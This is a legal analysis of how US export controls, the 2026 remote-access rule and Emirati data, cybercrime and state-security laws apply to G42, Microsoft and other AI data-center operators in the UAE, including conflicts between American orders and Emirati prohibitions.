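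Ownership by a listed American company might make that decision unnecessary, because those companies' approvals extend to their subsidiaries and have no end date. If Microsoft bought a controlling stake in G42, G42 could argue that it was Microsoft's subsidiary and covered by Microsoft's entry. It would also gain access to the goods under Strategic Trade Authorization, which its own entry does not allow. A group of American investment funds could not give G42 that status, because none of them is on the list.

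*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. G42 might incorporate in the United States, move its headquarters there or sell most of its shares to Americans, and each step would expose it to different American orders.

### Whether site conditions survive

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that Washington gave up much of its control in July. G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments. They write that the limits on Chinese customers' remote access to UAE data centers also ended, because those limits were conditions of licenses that no longer apply. They conclude that the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, and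 that it is unclear what Washington got in return.

The export regulations support them on the main legal point, even for chips that arrived before July. Under section 750.7, licence conditions stop binding exporters and foreign recipients once the same goods can be shipped without a licence, unless the conditions would also apply to a licence-free shipment. Microsoft's chips now appear to meet that test, and so do G42's until April 2027. If G42 then loses its approval, the section does not provide for restoring the old conditions, so BIS would probably have to write new ones into a new licence.

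Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism of the rule inaccurate and said the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Some protections remain. Approved entities are still subject to Part 744 of the regulations, which restricts shipments to blacklisted organizations and for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. Companies may also keep the security systems they built for earlier licences, and Morgan Lewis expects those systems to influence what Washington asks of others in the region. G42 has agreed to build one such system, a "common operating picture" meant to show US officials who uses its chips.

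But Part 744 mostly restricts what companies may do with the chips. It does not require G42 to report regularly on a site or keep particular people out of the building, though a licence can. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but it needs Emirati cooperation to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the exporter reported them and are being used as approved.

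Washington can still threaten to restore the licence requirement. Export rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment procedures, so BIS could remove an entity from the list as quickly as it added one. A company waiting for billions of dollars' worth of chips would probably take an informal request from BIS seriously. But a threat to future supplies is a weaker basis for inspections than an existing condition that the company must admit inspectors, because Washington would have to be willing to carry out the threat against a close partner.

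### Chips that are already in the building

If G42 loses its approval in April 2027, it will not have to return or switch off chips it received lawfully. The licence requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so G42 would not need a licence to keep a chip in the same rack, doing the same work for the same user. G42 would need a licence to receive more chips, and the buyer might need one if G42 sold its existing chips to another Emirati company.

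The rules on maintenance are less clear. A replacement processor is a new export, although an exception for one-for-one replacement parts might cover it. The controls also apply to some of the software and technical information that go with advanced chips, so an engineer who helped G42 reconfigure a cluster might need permission. Routine help with uncontrolled software would remain legal. G42 could probably keep an existing cluster running for years but would find it hard to expand or upgrade it.

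The position changes if somebody has broken the rules. General Prohibition 10 of the regulations forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service a controlled item if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. So G42 could not lawfully run chips it knew a supplier had exported illegally, and an American company could not maintain them. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from transactions in controlled goods and usually forbids others to service those it already has.

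Such orders do not stop an owner who is determined to keep a machine running. In April 2022 BIS issued a denial order against the Russian airline Aeroflot for operating controlled aircraft without permission. The order covered servicing and spare parts, but Aeroflot kept flying its Boeings inside Russia. A cluster in Abu Dhabi could likewise keep running without American approval unless someone shut it down remotely or cut its power.

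Washington has more influence over the campus's growth than over its existing machines. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will have about an eighth of the computing power planned for the full one-gigawatt campus, so most of the chips have yet to arrive. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the US-UAE partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. In November 2025, G42 received permission to buy 35,000 chips, which would be 7% of that annual limit.

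The April deadline might also change who owns the new chips. Chips can ship without a licence only if the company that finally receives them and every end user are approved. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, warn exporters to check all these parties, not only the purchaser. If G42 receives the chips for Stargate UAE and loses its approval, the whole shipment would need a licence again, even though OpenAI and Oracle remain on the list. Oracle could avoid this by taking delivery of the chips and running them itself. Under the rule's wording, G42 might even be able to pay for them. The deadline would then have moved control of the chips from an Emirati company to an American one, even though G42's ownership had not changed.

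### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in another country, unless a licence condition barred the data center from serving that company.

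The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely closed this gap on 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by renting through an Emirati subsidiary.

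The rule can also apply after the chips have arrived. In effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a change of customer as a change in the chip's use, and so as a transfer within the country. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the data center's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must have a licence before the data center begins to provide that much computing power to such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original export.

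The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings of Stargate UAE. Data centers count together if their operators have networked them to work as one, so an operator could not stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings in Abu Dhabi connected in this way.

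Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in Macau or D:5 countries. Centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

All of this applies in the UAE. Companies approved in July are not exempt, because the new requirement is in Part 744. Core42 would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company even while it remained on the approved list, and so would Microsoft. The new rule also requires destination-based licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but the UAE is not in that group.

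The rule restores part of what Leber and colleagues thought Washington had lost in July. The protection is narrower than Microsoft's 2024 licence, which barred anyone from a D:5 country from training a model of any size at the site. This rule requires no licence for a Chinese company to rent 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi, and BIS will judge larger requests case by case. The rule also does not restore the old restrictions on who may enter the building. Its most useful effect for an inspector may be that operators need good records of their large customers and who owns them.

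An operator in Abu Dhabi could argue that BIS has gone beyond its powers. Congress authorized BIS to control the export, re-export and transfer of items, and a customer who logs in from Shanghai receives no item. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements as "significant but contestable". But the export control statute rules out most of the usual court review of agency decisions, so the operator would struggle to get a judge to hear this argument.

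BIS would find it easier to punish Microsoft than G42 for breaking the rule. Data centers that keep serving these customers without a licence after the 90 days "face future export restrictions", so the main pressure on a foreign owner is again the risk of losing access to new chips. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status. The UAE could lose its place in Group A:5 if it protected a company that ignored the rule.

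### If G42 became American

The April deadline has prompted G42 to consider selling shares. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the buyers might be American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Leber and colleagues cite a reported promise by Emirati officials that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and it declined to discuss confidential talks.

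G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake, but their stakes have not made it subject to American courts. A majority American stake would not necessarily do so either, because the law treats a company as separate from its shareholders. The table compares the likely effects of three kinds of deal, assuming Core42 remains an Emirati company.

| American order | G42 today | Americans own most shares | A new US parent controls G42 | G42 itself incorporates in the US |
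|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on its chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctions on Iran and Cuba | Only for dealings with a US connection | Probably, if one American owner controls it | Yes | Yes |
| Most other sanctions | Only for dealings with a US connection | Little change | Little change for G42, but the parent must comply | Yes |
| Grand jury subpoena for G42's business records | Only if it has enough dealings with the US | Also through an owner that controls the records | Yes, through the parent | Yes |
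| CLOUD Act warrant for Core42 customers' files | Only if Core42 has enough dealings with the US | Little change, unless a cloud provider controls Core42 | Uncertain | Probably, if G42 controls the files |

If several American funds each bought a small stake, Washington would gain little, because no single fund would control G42's records.

A new American parent would expose G42's leases, chip inventories and correspondence to grand jury subpoenas. Customers' files would be harder to obtain, because Core42, which provides the service, would still be Emirati, and a parent that only held shares might not count as a provider under the CLOUD Act. Prosecutors could argue that the parent controlled the whole business in practice, but their argument would be stronger if the cloud contracts and encryption keys also moved to the American company.

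Incorporating G42 itself in the United States would have the widest effect. G42 would become a US person under sanctions law, and its foreign branches would have to obey the same sanctions programs as Microsoft's foreign branches. US intelligence agencies could more easily make G42 comply with any section 702 surveillance directives still in force. But section 702 bars them from targeting US persons, and a company incorporated in the United States normally counts as one, so G42 might gain some protection from surveillance unless the UAE openly acknowledged that it directed and controlled the company.

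American owners with enough votes could also appoint directors and replace managers, and so adopt an inspection policy for G42's sites without waiting for a court order or a licence condition. But a deal could give Americans most of G42's profits while Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati shareholders kept most of the voting rights. Because BIS has not defined "US company", it could accept that this deal satisfies the preamble, even if the same people continued to run G42.

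## Emirati law and the power of the place

Supporters of the UAE's authority start from the territorial principle. An American operator's local company exists under Emirati law, and its foreign staff need residence visas to live there. Supporters can add that the United States applies the same principle at home. American law generally forbids US providers to give the contents of customers' communications directly to a foreign government, so they can argue that Washington has no good objection in principle when the UAE forbids the same companies to give Emirati files to American prosecutors.

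This case is much stronger for some Emirati laws than for others. The personal data law would do little to stop a US court order. The criminal law on secrets would do far more, because Emirati police can arrest people who break it.

### The data-protection law

The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), also known as Decree-Law 45, took effect in January 2022. It covers companies in the UAE that process personal data, and companies abroad that process the data of people in the UAE. A cloud company is usually a "processor", which handles data on a customer's behalf. Article 8 requires processors to follow the customer's instructions and bars them from disclosing personal data unless the law authorizes it.

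Article 22 lets companies send personal data to countries that the data regulator has approved, either because their laws protect it adequately or because they have a data-protection agreement with the UAE. Article 23 allows transfers to other countries in certain cases, including when a transfer is necessary "to fulfil obligations and establish rights before judicial entities" or for international judicial cooperation.

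Microsoft could argue that producing a file for a New York judge fulfils an obligation before a judicial entity, because the first exception is not limited to Emirati courts. The UAE could reply that if any foreign court order were enough, the separate exception for judicial cooperation would have almost no purpose. The UAE's reading is more natural, but the text does not settle the question. Article 23 leaves the detailed conditions to executive regulations, which might have settled it.

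The Cabinet has never issued those regulations, although Article 28 gave it until March 2022 to do so. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that they were still missing in June 2026, and the Emirati law firm Al Tamimi agrees in *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data*. EdLaw's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)* reports that a search of the official legislation portal on 20 September 2026 also found none. EdLaw considers the main duties to be in force anyway, but companies' six-month compliance period begins only when the regulations are issued. The decree-law also sets no fines itself, because Article 26 leaves the list of violations and penalties to another Cabinet decision.

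It is also unclear who would enforce the law. The Data Office was supposed to, but it never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis. On 14 June 2026 the government announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which absorbs the office and reports to the Cabinet. The minister of state for AI will lead it. Its duties include expanding international AI partnerships, so the agency that polices American operators may also be responsible for attracting them.

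Article 2 of Decree-Law 45 exempts government data, government bodies that process personal data, and personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. The law therefore does not cover an Abu Dhabi agency's files on Azure. It also does not cover most of the records an AI inspector would want, such as chip inventories and power readings, because they are not about identifiable people. The law mainly protects consumers, employees and the customers of ordinary businesses. It clearly prohibits unauthorized disclosure of their data, but it is uncertain how that prohibition applies to a US warrant, and the UAE has no working system for punishing a breach.

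### Health, bank and government data

Decree-Law 45 also exempts health and banking data that have their own legislation. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, covers both laws, Federal Law 2 of 2019 for health and Decree-Law 6 of 2025 for banking.

Article 13 of the health law is the clearest localization rule, meaning a rule that data must stay in the country. It forbids anyone to store, process or transfer Emirati patients' health information abroad unless the health authorities allow an exception. A 2021 ministerial decision permits exceptions for purposes such as research, insurance and remote treatment. Microsoft would violate Article 13 if it sent a hospital's records to a US court without an exception, although the penalty is only a fine.

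Banks must keep customers' information confidential, and the central bank's outsourcing rules require Emirati banks to keep their main customer records in the UAE. These rules help explain why First Abu Dhabi Bank would want an American cloud company with data centers in the country. But a bank can obey the storage rule and still leave its records open to a CLOUD Act order if engineers near Seattle can read the records on a server in Abu Dhabi. The duty of confidentiality and the criminal law on disclosure together offer stronger protection than the storage rule.

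Many of the storage and security rules for government data are technical standards and contract terms. The UAE telecoms regulator's 2020 Information Assurance Regulation sets security requirements for public bodies and for companies the authorities designate as critical. Dubai's Electronic Security Center certifies cloud providers that want to serve the emirate's public bodies. An operator that broke such rules would probably lose its certification or its government customers. It is unclear how far the rules bind an operator that serves only private companies, or a cluster that OpenAI uses for its own models.

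### The criminal law on secrets

Two decree-laws that the president issued on 20 September 2021 contain the prohibitions that matter most. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) is the cybercrime law, and its *Federal Law by Decree of 2021 Promulgating the Crimes and Penalties Law* (2021), Decree-Law 31, is the general penal code.

Recent amendments to the cybercrime law and the penal code concern other subjects. HAS Law Firm's *Combating Rumors and Cybercrimes* describes a 2024 change to the cybercrime law's article on promoting terrorist groups. The UAE government's *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي رقم (13) لسنة 2025* (2025) replaced four articles of the penal code, none of them about state secrets. An October 2026 amendment decriminalized attempted suicide, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE amends provisions of Crimes and Penalties Law*.

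Under the cybercrime law, government data includes any nonpublic electronic data that belongs to a government entity. A company counts as a government entity if a federal or local public body holds at least 25% of it. The state investor Mubadala owns more than a third of First Abu Dhabi Bank, so the bank's confidential files on Azure count as government data. G42's confidential files would too if its state investors together hold at least 25% of the company, but G42 does not publish a full list of its shareholders.

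The table sorts the main crimes by how clearly they would apply to an American operator. The prison terms assume the code's usual maximum of 15 years where an article sets only a minimum.

| Provision | What it punishes | Prison term | How clearly it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime law, Article 7 | Taking or disclosing confidential government data without permission | 7 to 15 years, or at least 10 if the act harms the UAE | Clear prohibition |
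| Cybercrime law, Article 8 | Doing the same with a licensed business's confidential data | 5 to 15 years | Clear prohibition |
| Cybercrime law, Article 45 | Disclosing secrets learned at work without permission | 6 months to 3 years, a fine, or both | Clear prohibition |
| Penal code, Article 432 | Disclosing professional secrets when neither the law nor their owner permits it | 1 to 3 years, a fine, or both; 3 to 5 years for people doing public service | Clear prohibition |
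| Penal code, Article 177 | Giving a foreign state official documents that the authorities have forbidden anyone to publish | Life | Clear if such a ban exists |
| Penal code, Article 178 | Collecting information without authorization in order to give it to a foreign state or organization | 3 to 15 years | Clear wording, uncertain limits |
| Cybercrime law, Article 22 | Giving anyone unauthorized information that would harm the UAE's interests or reputation | 3 to 15 years | Uncertain, because it depends on harm |
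| Penal code, Article 166 | Giving a foreign state a defense secret | Life or death | Uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a defense secret |
| Cybercrime law, Article 5 | Willfully disrupting the systems of a government entity or critical facility | 3 to 15 years | Uncertain for a shutdown that Washington orders |

Article 7 fits the example of the Abu Dhabi agency almost exactly. An engineer who copied the agency's confidential files and sent them to an American prosecutor would have acquired and revealed government data. Without permission, the engineer would face a minimum sentence of seven years. Article 8 gives similar protection to any business with an Emirati licence, so it also covers an ordinary trading company's secrets.

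The engineer could also be charged with hacking. The cybercrime law defines hacking to include access "in violation of the provisions of the license", so a Microsoft employee with a valid password could commit the offense by using it for a purpose the customer had not allowed. Hacking a government system to acquire its data is punishable by at least seven years in prison.

Article 178 is the most important provision for an AI inspection. It applies even if the information is not secret and the disclosure harms no one. Read literally, it would cover an employee who, without authorization from an Emirati authority, compiled a list of chips for the US Commerce Department or an international inspection agency. An Emirati court might read it more narrowly, since it is in a chapter on crimes against the state's external security. But few site managers would want to rely on that, and the simplest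 way to remove the risk is to get the government's permission first.

Besides military plans, "defense secrets" under Article 179 include political, economic, industrial and scientific information that only certain officials know and that the state has an interest in keeping secret. Details of an AI system that the Emirati armed forces use would probably qualify, but the number of chips in a commercial cluster probably would not, especially after the companies have announced it.

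Article 5 of the cybercrime law could apply if OpenAI switched off Stargate UAE on Washington's orders. If G42 owns the chips and counts as a government entity, the operator would be interrupting government equipment. Unlike Articles 7 and 8, Article 5 does not mention permission, though a court could hardly treat every planned maintenance shutdown as a crime. The operator's best defense would be a contract allowing it to suspend service. Even if G42 is not a government entity, Article 4 punishes willful disruption of anyone's system with at least a year in prison, a fine, or both.

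### Whether a foreign order is an excuse

Cloud contracts commonly let the provider disclose data when the law compels it. If a ministry signed such a contract, Microsoft could argue that the ministry had consented in advance to disclosure under a US warrant. But the cybercrime law requires permission from the person who has the power to grant it, and prosecutors could argue that the official who signed the contract had no power to release state secrets. They could also argue that the clause covers only Emirati orders. The contract's wording could therefore determine whether an engineer who disclosed the data had committed a serious crime.

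The penal code offers two other defenses. Under Article 56, an act is not a crime if the person commits it while performing a duty "imposed by the law" and has legal authorization. An Emirati judge would almost certainly read "the law" as Emirati law. Article 65 excuses people who are forced to commit a crime, or who need to commit one to protect themselves, other people or property from serious and imminent danger. The person must have had no other way to prevent the danger, and the crime must be proportionate to it.

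A company facing daily contempt fines could argue that its property was in danger. But it could usually try other options first, such as appealing, asking the customer for consent or urging prosecutors to go through the Emirati government. A person threatened with jail by an American judge would have a stronger argument.

Article 64 of the cybercrime law rules out conflicting laws and contracts as an excuse for disobeying official orders to remove or block online content. The article does not cover the disclosure crimes, so a defense lawyer could argue that a conflicting duty may sometimes count as an excuse for disclosure. This argument is weak, and it would not stop prosecutors from bringing a case. A US court would decide separately how much weight to give the risk of prosecution in the UAE.

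The larger weakness in the Emirati case is that data can be disclosed secretly. An engineer in Washington State can copy a file without the customer noticing, and an American judge can forbid Microsoft to tell the customer. The UAE cannot punish anyone for a disclosure that nobody there discovers. The prohibitions matter most when the disclosure is public, when it needs help from local staff, or when the customer holds the keys and keeps its own access logs. An inspection would involve at least the first two, so the operator could not hide it from the host state.

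### The free zones and the AI campus

The UAE has dozens of free zones, where companies get special tax, ownership or licensing rules. Two of them, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), also have their own civil and commercial laws and English-language courts. Each has a data-protection law and a commissioner to enforce it. Morgan Lewis reports that both commissioners issue decisions and impose sanctions, while federal enforcement has barely begun.

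Article 28 of the Dubai centre's DIFC Law 5 of 2020 allows a company to disclose personal data at a public authority's request if it meets certain conditions. The company must first check that the request is valid and proportionate, assess the risk to the people concerned and, where practical, get written assurances that the authority will respect their rights. The rule covers authorities with power over any part of the company's group, so it would apply to an American request that reached a Dubai subsidiary through its parent. Article 28 would therefore let a company obey many US orders for personal data.

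Federal criminal law applies in both zones, because the federal statute that allows financial free zones exempts them only from civil and commercial law. ADGM publishes the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) on its website. A company that followed every step in the Dubai centre's Article 28 could still commit a crime if the file contained confidential government data. The zone's commercial courts could not try the case, because they have no criminal jurisdiction.

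It is uncertain which data law covers the AI campus. The federal law, Decree-Law 45, should apply to companies established there, because the campus is on the mainland, while ADGM occupies Al Maryah and Al Reem islands in the city of Abu Dhabi. Putting the campus in an ordinary industrial free zone would not change this, because the law exempts free-zone companies only if their zone has its own data-protection legislation.

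ATB Legal's *Data Protection in the UAE* explains that the applicable regime depends on where an organization is established as well as where it processes data. ADGM's regulations apply to a company established in the zone even when its servers are elsewhere. If Oracle or OpenAI served customers through an ADGM company, that company would answer to ADGM's commissioner, who can impose fines of up to $28 million, while a mainland company that ran the building would come under the federal law. Emirati criminal law would apply to both companies.

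### What the authorities can demand

The prohibitions limit what an operator may give to the US government. Emirati officials also have the power to require an operator to give them things, as the next table shows.

| Authority | Main power over an operator | Is the text public? | How clearly it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prosecutors | Search premises, seize evidence and question staff | Yes | Clear power to compel |
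| Cybersecurity authorities and the attorney general | Order companies to remove or block illegal content | Yes | Clear power to compel |
| Data regulator | Demand records of how a company processes personal data | Yes, but without regulations | Clear power, uncertain enforcement |
| Telecoms regulator | Set conditions for licensed network companies | Yes | Clear for networks, uncertain for cloud operators |
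| State Security Apparatus | Search and detain people, and demand files | No | Clear for people and public bodies, uncertain for private companies' files |
| Executive authority under martial law | Take over legislative, judicial and executive functions | Yes | Clear, but only after a declaration |

Public prosecutors have the most direct power. Under the criminal procedure law, Decree-Law 38 of 2022, they run investigations and can authorize searches and seizures without first asking a judge. American officers would normally need a judge's warrant. The UAE's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, as Chambers notes, but only "in accordance with the law", so the legislature can decide when officials may read them.

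An operator that tries to block a search can commit another crime. Article 18 of the cybercrime law covers anyone responsible for an information system who hides or tampers with evidence of a cybercrime to obstruct investigators. It would clearly apply if the operator deleted a disputed file remotely from Seattle after police had arrived in Abu Dhabi. Refusing to hand over an encryption key might count as hiding evidence, but the article does not mention keys or passwords.

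The power to order companies to remove content could affect OpenAI more than a company that only rents out servers. Illegal content includes anything whose circulation would harm the UAE's security or interests, its friendly relations with other countries, or public confidence in its authorities. An official might apply that definition to a chatbot's answers. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $82,000 to $272,000), and the authorities can block its service.

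The company can appeal, first by complaining to the authority that issued the order within three working days. The authority has a week to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company then has another week to go to a federal court in Abu Dhabi, which must decide within seven days, in private and with no further appeal. While its complaint or appeal is pending, the company can still be punished for disobeying the order. The court review is real, but a judge has little time to examine a technical or political dispute.

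Decree-Law 45 lets the data regulator ask for a company's processing records. For other information, the regulator needs a decision from the competent judicial authority, a safeguard that the security laws lack. Until the new federal authority begins enforcement, the power is mostly theoretical.

Network companies need licences under the telecoms decree-law of 2003, and the regulator can attach conditions to those licences, according to Chambers. The same regulator confronted BlackBerry in 2010. A cloud company that does not run a public network may not need such a licence. The government can still pressure the Emirati carriers that connect the data center to the outside world, but a carrier can hand over only the traffic it sees, and encryption would usually make that traffic unreadable.

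The government's emergency powers are wider. A UAE statute allows it to declare martial law when war or armed aggression endangers public security. The declaration names a body to run the state's legislative, judicial and executive affairs, and that body can create temporary courts. The Iranian strikes of 2026 were the kind of event the statute exists for, so this power is not purely theoretical for an operator.

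### The State Security Apparatus

The State Security Apparatus is the UAE's highest authority on security matters and answers only to the president. Its powers come from Decree-Law 2 of 2003, which the government amended in 2011. The government has never published the decree-law, although the constitution requires every law to appear in the Official Gazette within two weeks, according to MENA Rights Group's *The UAE State Security Apparatus* (2022). The Geneva-based legal group worked from a copy of the decree-law that the Emirates Detainees Advocacy Center had obtained and put online.

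According to that copy, agents can search people and homes. Senior officers can hold suspects for up to three days, and the head of the apparatus can hold them for 60 days, then another 30, before sending them to prosecutors. The head can also deport foreign suspects at any time. The apparatus may collect information about any activity that harms the economy and "may resort to any measure that it sees fit" against social phenomena it considers a threat.

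The apparatus's power over company files is less clear. Article 19 lets it request any files it thinks necessary and requires "all governmental, federal, local or other authorities" to cooperate. That wording describes public bodies, so "other authorities" probably doesn't include Microsoft. But the law also lets the apparatus open security offices in companies the government has invested in. G42 appears to qualify, since the UAE's sovereign wealth fund backs it. The apparatus could therefore have an office inside the group that owns an American operator's building. It could then ask that group for the lease, visitor records or camera footage without approaching the American company.

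All this depends on a leaked text that may be out of date, because the 2011 amendments are also unpublished. But there is good evidence that the law exists and is very broad. In 2022 the UN Committee against Torture criticized its "vague and overbroad terminology" and asked the UAE to publish the rules. Without an official text, an operator's lawyers cannot rely on any limits in the law.

*Fifty Years Since Establishment, UAE State Security Apparatus Should End Widespread Abuses* (2024), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and two other groups, concludes that the apparatus can act without institutional, judicial or financial oversight. The groups accuse its agents of torture, secret detention and forced disappearances, especially after more than 100 people signed a petition for democratic reforms in 2011. In a mass trial of 94 people in 2013, the court sentenced 69 to between 7 and 15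 years in prison.

MENA Rights Group also found that the courts give defendants little protection in state-security cases. A special prosecution office brings the charges, the Abu Dhabi Federal Court of Appeal hears the case, and the only appeal is to the State Security Chamber of the Federal Supreme Court. The executive appoints the judges of both courts. The group says judges in the 2013 trial relied largely on confessions and did not investigate defendants' claims that agents had tortured them.

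These groups studied the treatment of political critics, most of them Emirati. Their evidence shows that if officials decided to treat a dispute over data as a security matter, the defendant could not count on a judge to stop them. It does not establish that the UAE would treat an American cloud engineer as it treated those critics, and the government has strong commercial reasons not to.

A data dispute could easily become a security matter. Article 71 of the cybercrime law classifies disclosing government data as a crime against state security, along with any other crime in that law committed for the benefit of a foreign country. An employee who disclosed an ordinary company's secrets for personal gain would face a normal criminal case, but one who disclosed them to help an American investigation could face the security courts. Article 60 also makes acting for a foreign country an aggravating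 circumstance, so complying with an American order could increase the sentence.

### Who bears the penalty

When a crime normally carries a prison term, a company convicted of it under the penal code usually pays a fine of no more than 5 million dirhams, about $1.4 million. That is a trivial sum for Microsoft. Contempt fines on the schedule an American judge set for Twitter would add up to more than that by the fifth day.

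Article 56 of the cybercrime law also requires the court to confiscate devices that an offender used in the crime. A single rack of advanced AI chips can cost more than the maximum fine, so losing even a few racks would matter to the local business. The article protects the rights of third parties who acted in good faith, so G42 might keep its chips if it did not know what an American operator was doing with them.

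Individuals face much heavier punishment. Article 58 of the cybercrime law makes the person who actually manages a company liable to the same penalties as the offender if that person knew about the crime and helped cause it by neglecting a management duty. A country manager who learned of a plan to send a ministry's files to the United States and neglected a duty to stop it could face at least seven years in prison. A manager who knew nothing should be safe, because Article 2 of the penal code forbids convicting one person for another's crime.

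Some employees may also count as Emirati public servants, which exposes them to longer sentences. Article 5 of the penal code includes everyone who works for a company in which the government owns any stake, so Khazna's staff probably qualify. The article extends similar treatment to people who do work connected to public service under a contract with such a body, which could include a Microsoft engineer who maintains a ministry's cloud. For all of these people, disclosing a professional secret carries three to five years in prison, while others might only be fined. Disclosing a defense secret entrusted to them carries life in prison.

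Citizenship of a friendly country does not prevent a prosecution. In May 2018 Emirati officers arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been researching the country's security policy. He denied spying, but a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced him to life in prison that November. The president pardoned him five days later, after protests from the British government. Hedges had no multinational employer to lobby for him, and Washington would probably press harder for a Microsoft manager. But he spent more than six months in detention before the pardon, and a company deciding whether to obey a US order would have to consider what might happen to its staff before diplomats could free them.

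Microsoft could protect its local employees by handling American orders entirely in the United States and telling nobody in Abu Dhabi. Its American staff would still be subject to Emirati law. Article 17 of the penal code treats a crime as committed in the UAE if any part of it, or its result, occurs there. That would cover an engineer near Seattle who copied a file from an Abu Dhabi server. The cybercrime law also applies abroad when the crime involves a government entity's systems or affects the UAE's security or interests.

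Emirati police cannot arrest the engineer in Seattle, and American courts would be very unlikely to extradite someone for obeying an American warrant. The engineer would risk arrest mainly when traveling to the UAE, even just to change planes in Dubai or for a business trip to Abu Dhabi.

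## The case that agreements have settled the conflict

Microsoft, G42 and officials of both governments promote the more hopeful view that an operator in Abu Dhabi should seldom receive conflicting orders, because the two states have already agreed on what it must do. The UAE Embassy describes a "framework of interlocking commitments" for American technology in the country. The main commitments are a contract between Microsoft and G42, a short statement by the two governments, and two G42 security systems, one in use and one still in development.

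These commitments grew out of American worries about China. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether Washington could trust G42 with advanced technology. Emirati officials learned from him what changes Washington expected. Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* reports that G42 reached an understanding with BIS to shrink its presence in China or face possible punishment. G42 cut its ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, and Microsoft invested five months later.

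So the UAE's main AI company changed course without a court order or a published rule. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* finds that Emirati officials accept the security reasons for American export controls but are frustrated by how Washington applies them. The two governments therefore want much the same thing when it comes to keeping chips away from China, but their interests are much further apart when an American court seeks an Emirati ministry's files.

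### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

Despite its name, the IGAA is a contract between two companies. Microsoft calls it binding, but neither government is a party. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a May 2024 Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today and based on an interview with Brad Smith. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says the contract covers cybersecurity, data protection, export controls and responsible AI.

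Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42's duties include finding out who is using Microsoft's technology, preventing Chinese firms from training AI models with it, and complying with American regulations as they change. The last duty could extend Washington's reach, because a new American rule would become a contractual obligation for G42 even if US regulators had trouble enforcing it against an Emirati company.

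Smith also said that a second phase of the deal might bring model weights to the UAE. Nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, so Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data center, with tighter limits on who could enter, for the chips and weights. The companies had not yet settled these details.

Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), a joint release with G42, describes how the contract works. A compliance committee of the two companies meets every quarter, their teams review progress every week, and both governments provide "support and oversight". G42 also has a policy of not doing business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of sanctioned and restricted parties. If Washington added an Emirati company to that list, G42's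 own policy would require it to drop that company as a customer, even without an American order to do so.

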